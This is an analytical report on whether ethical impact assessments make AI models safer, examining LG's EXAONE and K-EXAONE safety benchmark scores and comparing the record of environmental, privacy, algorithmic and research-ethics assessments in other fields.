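LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) includes detailed results for mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools, but no safety test. LG published safety scores for EXAONE 4.0 six months later, as a comparison in its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026).

The table shows results in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Both safety scores are the percentage of answers an AI judge rated safe. KGC-Safety is LG's own test, and WildJailbreak is a public test of how well models resist a wide range of harmful requests. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge, and IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

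| Model | Parameters | MMLU-Pro | IFBench | KGC-Safety | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 81.8 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 83.8 | 67.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 80.7 | 69.5 | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 84.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 85.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 79.1 |

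EXAONE 4.0 came last on both safety tests, and on WildJailbreak it was 16 points behind the next model. Without reasoning, it scored even lower, with 45.6 on KGC-Safety and 49.6 on WildJailbreak. These figures don't prove that it was less safe than EXAONE 3.5, because LG hasn't published results for both models on the same safety test. Scores from different kinds of test aren't directly comparable, since choosing between ready-made answers is easier than writing a safe one.

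By July 2025, LG required an ethical impact assessment for every research project. There are several possible reasons why this didn't prevent such a weak result:

- The assessments may have looked elsewhere. Most of the risks that LG's teams recorded in 2025 concerned data, and few were about what a model might write. A team could have resolved every copyright problem and still released a model that helped with harmful requests.
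- Safety wasn't a named goal of the training. LG lists five subjects for the first stage of fine-tuning, such as general knowledge and tool use, and four for the reasoning stage. None of them is safety.
- Training the model to reason may have weakened other behaviour. LG noticed that this stage made the model worse at other kinds of task and added another stage to correct the problem. It doesn't report whether the model had also become less likely to refuse harmful requests.
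- LG may have relied on the licence, which allows only research and educational use and forbids discriminatory or harmful content. A licence gives LG grounds to complain about misuse, but it doesn't change the model's answers.

LG hadn't yet published KGC-Safety when it released EXAONE 4.0, but WildJailbreak had been public since 2024. Either LG ran that test before the release and left a poor result out of the report, or its review process allowed the release of a model without a widely available check. In either case, a researcher who downloaded the model in July 2025 had no safety score to go by.

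The problem may have continued. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model, built on the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, that can also interpret images. This time LG included safety among the goals of training, but the report again lists no safety test, so readers can't tell whether the new training fixed the old weakness.

### How LG's taxonomy shaped its test and its training

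LG calls its list of 226 risks the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, or K-AUT. It wrote the list because it considered existing risk taxonomies too Western to deal with Korean history, law and politics. LG bases its criteria for universal human values on UN declarations and similar standards, and its criteria for social safety on academic evidence, expert guidelines and national laws. The criteria for Korean sensitivities come from the constitution, Korean statutes and established historical facts, and those for future risks come from international AI principles and research on predicting new dangers.

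One of the 226 entries is discrimination against people who have fled North Korea. A response fails if it denies that they are South Korean citizens with equal rights, for example by describing them as foreigners. A test question assumes that they aren't really citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. A safe answer has to correct that assumption.

A general heading such as "discrimination" would leave out this useful detail. Some other entries measure something other than harm to people. For example, LG's list of Korean sensitivities includes propaganda that violates the country's national security law, so a high score partly reflects compliance with Korean law.

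LG used the taxonomy to build KGC-Safety, which has ten questions for each of the 226 risks, or 2,260 in total. Of each ten, four are straightforward, two are adversarial, two involve a longer conversation and two test other languages. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, judges whether each response is safe using the question and the criteria. Ten questions are too few to measure a single risk accurately. If a model gave unsafe answers to 10% of all possible questions about North Korean defectors, it would have a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

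The taxonomy also seems to have influenced the training. Myoungshin Kim, who heads LG AI Research's safety and trust office, has described K-AUT as "built-in" to EXAONE, according to Startup Recipe. LG also says it trains its models on weaknesses that its red teams find with the taxonomy. In the last stage of K-EXAONE's training, the model wrote several answers to each request. A scoring system rated them using fixed rules and a list of desirable qualities, and training then made the higher-rated answers more likely. Safety was one of five main subjects at this stage, along with chat, following instructions, using tools and creative writing.

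LG therefore controlled both the training and the test. Training a model to avoid the harms on a carefully written list is reasonable, but if the list leaves out a harm, the training will probably neglect it and the test won't reveal the omission. LG described how it removed copies of test questions from EXAONE 3.5's training data, but it didn't describe such a check for KGC-Safety.

On KGC-Safety, LG's own test, K-EXAONE beat Qwen3 by 29.9 points, but on WildJailbreak, a public test, it led by only 4.4. It beat gpt-oss-120b by 3.6 points on LG's test and lost to it by 8.3 on the public one. Knowledge of Korea explains little of the lead over Qwen3 on LG's test, because K-EXAONE was ahead by 26.4 points on universal human values and 30.8 on Korean sensitivities. LG's test seems to favour LG's model in general, either because of the model's training or because other developers define safe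 answers differently.

Even so, the improvement also appeared outside LG's own test. Between EXAONE 4.0 and K-EXAONE, unsafe answers fell by 91% on LG's KGC-Safety test (from 42.0% to 3.9%) and by 73% on WildJailbreak (from 37.2% to 10.1%). The WildJailbreak figure is better evidence of how much safer the new model was.

### What best explains the improvement?

Size is a poor explanation for K-EXAONE's higher scores. The model has seven times as many parameters as EXAONE 4.0, but it uses only 23 billion of them at a time, while EXAONE 4.0 uses all 32 billion. Among the competing models, the smallest, gpt-oss-120b, was much safer on both tests than the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2.

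General knowledge doesn't explain the gain either. K-EXAONE scored only two points higher than EXAONE 4.0 on MMLU-Pro. Across the five models in the table, the correlation between MMLU-Pro and KGC-Safety is about −0.2, so the more knowledgeable models did not tend to be safer.

Instruction-following ability is a stronger candidate. Its correlation with KGC-Safety is about 0.9, and K-EXAONE's score on IFBench was nearly twice EXAONE 4.0's. A model that follows instructions well may be better at applying rules about what it shouldn't write. However, the correlation is based on only five models, and it could have a simpler cause. Developers often teach models to follow instructions and to answer safely in the same final stage of training, as LG did with K-EXAONE, so careful work at this stage may improve both.

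Targeted safety training is the most convincing explanation for the higher scores. LG named safety as a goal for K-EXAONE but not for EXAONE 4.0, and scores rose sharply on both LG's own test and an outside one. To be more certain, LG would have to train a version of K-EXAONE without the safety material and compare the two.

An ethical impact assessment might still have led LG to introduce the safety training, but LG gives a different reason. K-EXAONE was part of a South Korean government programme that supplies developers with computing power for large national models. LG writes that developing such a model "necessitated a fundamental reevaluation of safety policies", because existing taxonomies were unsuitable for Korea. LG therefore attributes its taxonomy to its aim of building a national model. K-EXAONE's licence also allowed commercial use, unlike those of the earlier open models, so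 LG had more to lose if the model's outputs embarrassed customers.

### K-EXAONE 2.0 and a newer test

In its model card for K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research reports results for KGC-Safety and a newer test, ROK-FORTRESS.

| Model | KGC-Safety | ROK-FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

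If KGC-Safety still has 2,260 questions, a score of 99.8 means that K-EXAONE 2.0 failed only four or five. The next version can hardly score higher, so the test is now almost useless for measuring LG's further progress.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which LG doesn't seem to have written, contains 1,235 adversarial tasks on national security and public safety, including weapons, political violence and the leaking of sensitive military information. The tasks vary the language (English or Korean) and the setting (the United States or South Korea) separately, so researchers can tell whether a model responds less safely in Korean, in South Korean settings, or both. LG gives only an overall score, which doesn't separate the two effects.

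The older K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on KGC-Safety, LG's own test, but 60.9 on ROK-FORTRESS. LG couldn't have trained the model with ROK-FORTRESS in mind, because it released the model in January 2026 and the test appeared in May. The drop may be partly because the new tasks are harder or cover more specialised dangers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score also fell by about 35 points, but Qwen3.5's fell by only 6 and GLM-5.1's rose by 4, so the new test isn't much harder for every model.

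K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 28.6 points higher than its predecessor on ROK-FORTRESS. Greater knowledge is again an unlikely cause, because its MMLU-Pro score slipped from 83.8 to 83.5. The ability to follow instructions doesn't explain these results well either, because Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored between 76 and 77 on IFBench but ranged from 47.6 to 86.1 on ROK-FORTRESS. LG published its report about three months after ROK-FORTRESS appeared, so the company may have worked on the weaknesses that the test exposed. That would be a sensible use of an outside test, but it would also make K-EXAONE 2.0's score of 89.5 a less reliable guide to dangers the test doesn't cover.

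It is risky to credit an improvement in a company's models to its assessment, because rivals' models can improve without it. On LG's own test, the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 66.2 in January to 92.0 in August, and DeepSeek's rose from 73.0 to 82.8, although LG's assessors had no part in developing those models.

LG's model card also doesn't show how often K-EXAONE 2.0 refuses harmless requests, which KT and Google measure for their models. A near-perfect safety score makes that figure more important.

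A safer model can also do more harm in total if many more people use it. On ROK-FORTRESS, the share of unsafe results fell from 39.1% to 10.5%. If real users made similar requests, the total number of unsafe answers would still rise once they made more than about 3.7 times as many requests (39.1 ÷ 10.5). LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows far wider use than the research licences of its early models. For now, the model's size limits who can run their own copy, since LG's instructions call for two servers with eight powerful graphics processors each. But a company with that equipment could offer the model to millions of people.

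### What a valid comparison would need

To credit an assessment with making a model safer, an outsider would need a recorded finding, a mitigation that clearly follows from it, results from the same independent test before and after the mitigation, and a comparison model without it. None of LG's three main comparisons has all four.

| What is needed | EXAONE 3.0 to 3.5 | EXAONE 4.0 to K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE to 2.0 |
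|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded finding | Discrimination, described in general terms | None published | None published |
| A linked mitigation | Data checks, but no evidence of their separate effect | Safety training, which LG links to its taxonomy | None described in the model card |
| The same independent test | Government questions, which LG ran | WildJailbreak, which LG ran | ROK-FORTRESS, which LG ran |
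| A comparison model | None on this test | Rivals, but with many other differences | Rivals, but with many other differences |

The comparison model is the hardest to provide because no rival differs from EXAONE in only one respect, so the developer has to make one that does. This would be expensive for a model with 750 billion parameters, but a small model or a late stage of fine-tuning would be enough.

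Suppose LG's assessors record that an unfinished model favours job applicants from Seoul. Engineers could then fine-tune two copies with the same data, except that one also receives extra examples of fair hiring decisions. An outside laboratory would give 1,000 pairs of equally qualified candidates to both copies and to the previous version. In each pair, one candidate comes from Seoul and the other from a poorer province, so a fair model would choose the Seoul candidate about half the time. The results might look like this:

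| Model | How often it chooses the candidate from Seoul |
|---|---|
| Previous version | 70% |
| New version without the extra examples | 64% |
| New version with the extra examples | 55% |

The new version improved on the old one by 15 points. The mitigation, which added extra examples, accounted for 9 of those points and other changes to the model for 6, so simply comparing the two versions would overstate the mitigation's effect. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the 9 points is about 4 either way, so the mitigation almost certainly helped.

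The experiment would test whether the mitigation works, but not whether the assessment led to it, because engineers might have noticed the preference for Seoul during ordinary testing and added the same examples. Dated notes could help, particularly if they showed that the team had planned to release the model unchanged until an assessor raised the problem.

A stronger method would be to randomly choose which projects receive a full assessment first, and have outsiders test all of them before the rest are assessed. LG assesses about 60 projects a year, so each group would contain about 30. If outsiders found serious faults in half of the unassessed projects, they would have to find them in no more than about a quarter of the assessed ones for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only a few of those projects are foundation models, so several developers would have to pool their results to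 learn whether assessments make such models safer.

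## What does the record of impact assessment in other fields suggest?

More than 190 countries now have a system of environmental impact assessment, and some of these systems are over fifty years old. Despite this long record, researchers have mostly studied whether assessors follow the proper steps, and less often whether projects do less damage as a result. Caro-Gonzalez, Nita and colleagues (2023), in *From procedural to transformative*, reviewed 280 publications from 1997 to 2021 and found that procedure is still a large part of the research.

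### Do environmental assessments change projects?

*The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) brought together a dozen studies of outcomes, mostly from Europe. The effect of impact assessment appears smaller when the question is more demanding.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer modify the project? | Several UK studies | Yes, in about half to two-thirds of cases |
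| Did the assessment have a "substantial" or "considerable" influence on the planning officer's recommendation? | 40 UK planning decisions | Yes, in 35% of cases |
| Would the decision have gone the other way without the assessment? | The same UK research | Yes, in one case (3%) |
| Do assessments "always" or "often" avoid irreversible changes? | International survey, mainly of people in the field | 18% said yes |

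Many of the modifications were small. Developers adjusted a design or added a measure to limit damage, but seldom reconsidered basic choices such as location. The equivalent for a language model would be adding a filter without reconsidering whether to release the weights.

Most of these figures are also opinions, and people who work on assessments have reason to think well of them. In a Dutch government study of ten assessments, project documents showed an effect on the official decision in two cases. The number rose to four when the researchers also reconstructed how officials had reached each decision, and to six when they relied on what participants believed. Six may still be closer to the truth than two, because some influence is never documented.

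The figures may also miss deterrence, possibly the most valuable effect. For example, a developer who expects a serious assessment may never propose a motorway through a nature reserve. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence of such deterrence but point out that it is extremely hard to measure.

Projects are rarely refused outright after an assessment. Cashmore and colleagues report a survey of 14 jurisdictions in which six had refused none and the other eight had refused between 1% and 20%. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) found that from 2000 to June 2019, ministers and their officials approved 1,050 of the projects that needed full approval under the country's main environmental law and refused 11, or about 1% of those decided. They also rejected 10 proposals at the first stage as clearly unacceptable.

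A further 785 Australian projects had no final decision because they were still being assessed, had lapsed or had been withdrawn by the developer. If developers had withdrawn a tenth of the 785 because they expected a refusal, there would have been about seven times as many of these withdrawals as formal refusals. The totals don't show how many projects were withdrawn for this reason, and other countries may publish even less. *The contribution of EIA to decision making* reports that a researcher in South Africa spent 12 months asking for records of refusals and obtained only 17.

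Approval usually comes with conditions, such as limits on when or how a company may build, and nearly all the Australian approvals had them. But in 79% of the approvals ANAO examined, at least some of the conditions did not follow the department's own guidance or contained clerical or administrative errors. Such errors make it harder to check whether a company has complied.

### Were the predictions right?

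Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, compared 865 predictions made for 28 British projects with what had happened. They could check only 488 (56%), mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or it was too early to tell. Of those, 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate. The share for all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if every uncheckable prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right.

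Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. EIANZ, a body for environmental practitioners, agrees in its note *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessors rarely overlook an impact entirely. But it says they often misjudge an impact's size and tend to write as if they were more certain than they are.

AI developers could easily avoid the problem of vague predictions. An outsider could check a prediction such as "In 1,000 pairs of equally qualified candidates, the model will choose the one from Seoul no more than 55% of the time", whereas "The model may show regional bias" can hardly turn out to be false.

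### One privacy law, two departments

A 2002 US law requires federal agencies to assess privacy risks when they buy or develop technology that handles personal information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two departments assessed these risks when they planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Someone with a suitable device can read these chips from a distance, possibly without the owner knowing.

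The State Department's published assessment of its plan to put radio chips in passports was less than two pages long and didn't mention radio technology or any risk it might create. Staff had discussed whether the chips could be read secretly as early as January 2003, but the department didn't order tests until February 2005, several months after it had completed the assessment. After public criticism, it added shielding to the cover, a locking code and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. These changes gave passport holders some protection, but the assessment contributed little to them. The department also never properly considered whether radio chips were the right choice.

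The Department of Homeland Security planned to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. Its assessments described the system in detail, listed threats to privacy and matched them with safeguards. Its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met privacy and immigration groups, and the department used some of their points in later assessments and in the final design. In 2007, it dropped the chips because they couldn't reliably show who had left the country. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments greatly helped to expose this weakness, but they had no way to test that.

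The law was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan emphasise Kelly's position. She reported directly to the head of the department, prevented political superiors from editing the assessments, placed privacy specialists in programme teams, and helped set up an outside committee of experts. The State Department had given responsibility for privacy to a senior official with many other duties.

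Two cases can't show which of these arrangements mattered most. According to government figures for 2006, Homeland Security had no proper assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. An organisation can evidently do one excellent assessment and neglect most of the others, so a developer's best published assessment is a poor guide to its usual practice.

There is less public evidence on human rights assessments, since some, like those behind BSR's study of generative AI, remain unpublished.

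### Canada's compulsory questionnaire

Canada requires its federal departments to assess automated systems that make or support official decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the resulting score determines which safeguards are compulsory. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the final results before it starts using the system, and to update them on a schedule or when the system changes.

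Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported soon after the rule came in that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. More have followed, but nearly half of those published concern systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Officials told the Forum that IT departments often handled the early assessments, and that the quality improves when lawyers and subject specialists take part. Canada also uses expert peer review of the assessment and its supporting documents, and has issued a guide to the process (Government of Canada, 2025).

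The Canadian rules attach consequences to a high score and make the result public, two features that voluntary assessments usually lack. But a reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether a safeguard came from the assessment or was already planned. Departments could solve this by publishing the first draft too.

Publication may also do little for the people affected. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied the federal government's public register of AI systems, which is separate from the assessments. They found that it mostly describes AI as a reliable tool and gives little information about the decisions people might want to challenge. They warn of "visibility without contestability". A visa applicant gains little from reading about a system if she can't find out how it affected her application.

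### Stanford's condition for research funding

Since 2020, Stanford University has released some AI research grants only after the project completes an ethics and society review. Applicants write a short statement describing the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explaining how the project's design will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields comment on each statement. If these reviewers have concerns, the applicants have to respond.

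Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described the first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel asked for a response on all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One large team was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The team agreed to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room.

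Some commitments were weaker. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work was asked how it would stop employers from misusing them. It promised to protect the data and to explain the privacy features in all its papers, which an oppressive employer could ignore.

In a survey of the smaller projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval: 37% to 77%). Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects didn't reply. If the review had influenced none of those 12, the share across all 35 projects would be roughly 38% (0.58 × 23 ÷ 35).

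"Influenced" is also vague. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a specific change, one of whom had reconsidered the main research question. Six said it was too early to tell. The researchers had not been surveyed before the review, a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of it, and the people who ran the review also wrote the evaluation. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that researchers accept such a review, but weaker evidence that it changes their work.

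By late 2024, the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The most common concerns that reviewers and researchers noticed were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and making existing inequalities worse (60%). These figures don't measure how many projects changed.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, comparing documents instead of asking for opinions. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The researchers found 446 papers that had been flagged, rejected or withdrawn, and then made public again elsewhere. In 217 cases, the authors had done nothing visible about the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In only 76 (17%) had they changed their methods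 or procedures, for example by removing names from a dataset.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because Stanford's researchers hadn't started most of the work, while the conference authors had nearly finished theirs. Nishi and colleagues also couldn't count projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag, and some flags may have been mistaken. Still, the 17% figure is a reason for caution when authors say they revised a paper. In a smaller set of 25 cases, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

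### Paperwork and the case for it

Critics of impact assessment argue that these disappointing results are to be expected. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst pointed out in 2021 that only the company building a system has the knowledge to assess it, so any rule leaves the company a good deal of discretion. Companies will tend to use this discretion to avoid liability and protect profits. They can do so without lying, since a document will be accurate but almost useless if a legal department edits every sentence that might help someone sue.

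Jacob Metcalf and co-authors add that people construct "impacts". Iga Kozlowska's summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) explains that impacts are only proxies for the harm people experience. If the recruitment agency measures unfairness by counting complaints, for example, rejected applicants who don't know that the chatbot marked them down for their home province won't complain. The agency will then record no impact and can report complete success while the harm continues.

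According to this argument, a better questionnaire won't help much unless someone outside the company can demand changes. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a stronger system in which a government agency receives the assessment, requires consultation with the people affected, makes developers change the design where that could reduce harm, and publishes parts of the documents.

Selbst nevertheless supported assessments. Even if companies don't change much at first, regulators can learn from their documents how developers test systems and make decisions, and the work may gradually change attitudes within the industry. Some evidence supports this view. A Dutch study of 100 projects, cited by Cashmore and colleagues, found that 65% of environmental assessments had some indirect effect, such as building skills or changing people's values. At Stanford, one team realised that its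 software for predicting whether chemicals are toxic could help someone design a poison. The team found existing guidance inadequate and asked the reviewers for more, which led them to develop a framework that other teams can now use to prevent the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The reply is a convincing reason to keep doing assessments, but it doesn't show that a particular assessment protected anyone. It also depends on the record being honest and available, since regulators can't learn from a file that a company's lawyers have sanitized and withheld.

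### When assessments make a difference

The evidence is clearest on timing. One Stanford researcher said the panel's advice about data might have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data. Besides starting early, assessors need to stay involved until the developer has settled the design, because design changes can make their recommendations obsolete. Cashmore and colleagues cite research in which half of the projects changed after the environmental report came out.

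Outside reviewers notice risks that insiders miss. Stanford's panel raised new risks for 26 of the 35 small projects, even though the applicants had just written about the ethics of their own work. Some of those risks may have been trivial. Applicants also prepared more carefully because they knew others would read their statements. To avoid embarrassment, one team spent two hours thinking of ways its technology could be misused.

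A panel's power to refuse funding can influence researchers even if the panel never uses it. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, but researchers had to answer its questions to get funding. A refusal rate near zero is therefore compatible with both strong influence and rubber-stamping. Comparing the first version of each proposal with the approved one is the way to tell which occurred.

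Publication helps most when readers can act on what they learn. Despite the poor assessment, the passport chips became safer because critics could comment on the proposed rule before it was final. Independence within the organisation probably helps too, as Kelly's case suggests. All this evidence is weakened by the fact that organisations that already care about harm are more likely to start early, invite outsiders and appoint someone like Kelly, so a reluctant company that copied these arrangements might benefit less.

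### Which lessons apply to generative models?

The lesson about timing largely applies to AI models too, since a developer that has finished training is in much the same position as a researcher who has already collected the data. The case for outside review is stronger for a general-purpose model than for a road because the model has more uses.

Frequent releases of new model versions soon make a report obsolete, but they also let an AI developer check its predictions before the next release, while a road builder may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. To benefit from this faster feedback, the developer has to carry unresolved findings forward. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and developers could similarly start each assessment with the problems left over from the last one.

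The good record of environmental prediction probably doesn't carry over to generative AI. Wood and colleagues studied projects with a known site and purpose, so assessors could visit the place and talk to the neighbours. A foundation model has no known site or purpose, and millions of people can adapt it, so a record of six missed impacts in 28 projects would be exceptionally good. Stanford's reviewers, like Wang and colleagues, prefer to examine a technology in a particular setting.

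The biggest difference from other fields is that nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. In the international survey that Cashmore and colleagues report, 72% of respondents thought environmental assessments were very or moderately influential in setting the conditions of approval. Those conditions are useful only if someone can enforce them after the project starts. A developer can't enforce conditions on published weights, so the most common benefit of environmental assessment largely disappears for these models.

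Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and environmental assessment has its weakest record on irreversible changes. Only 18% of respondents in the same survey thought assessments always or often avoided them. A developer planning an open release therefore has good reason to let outsiders examine the model first.
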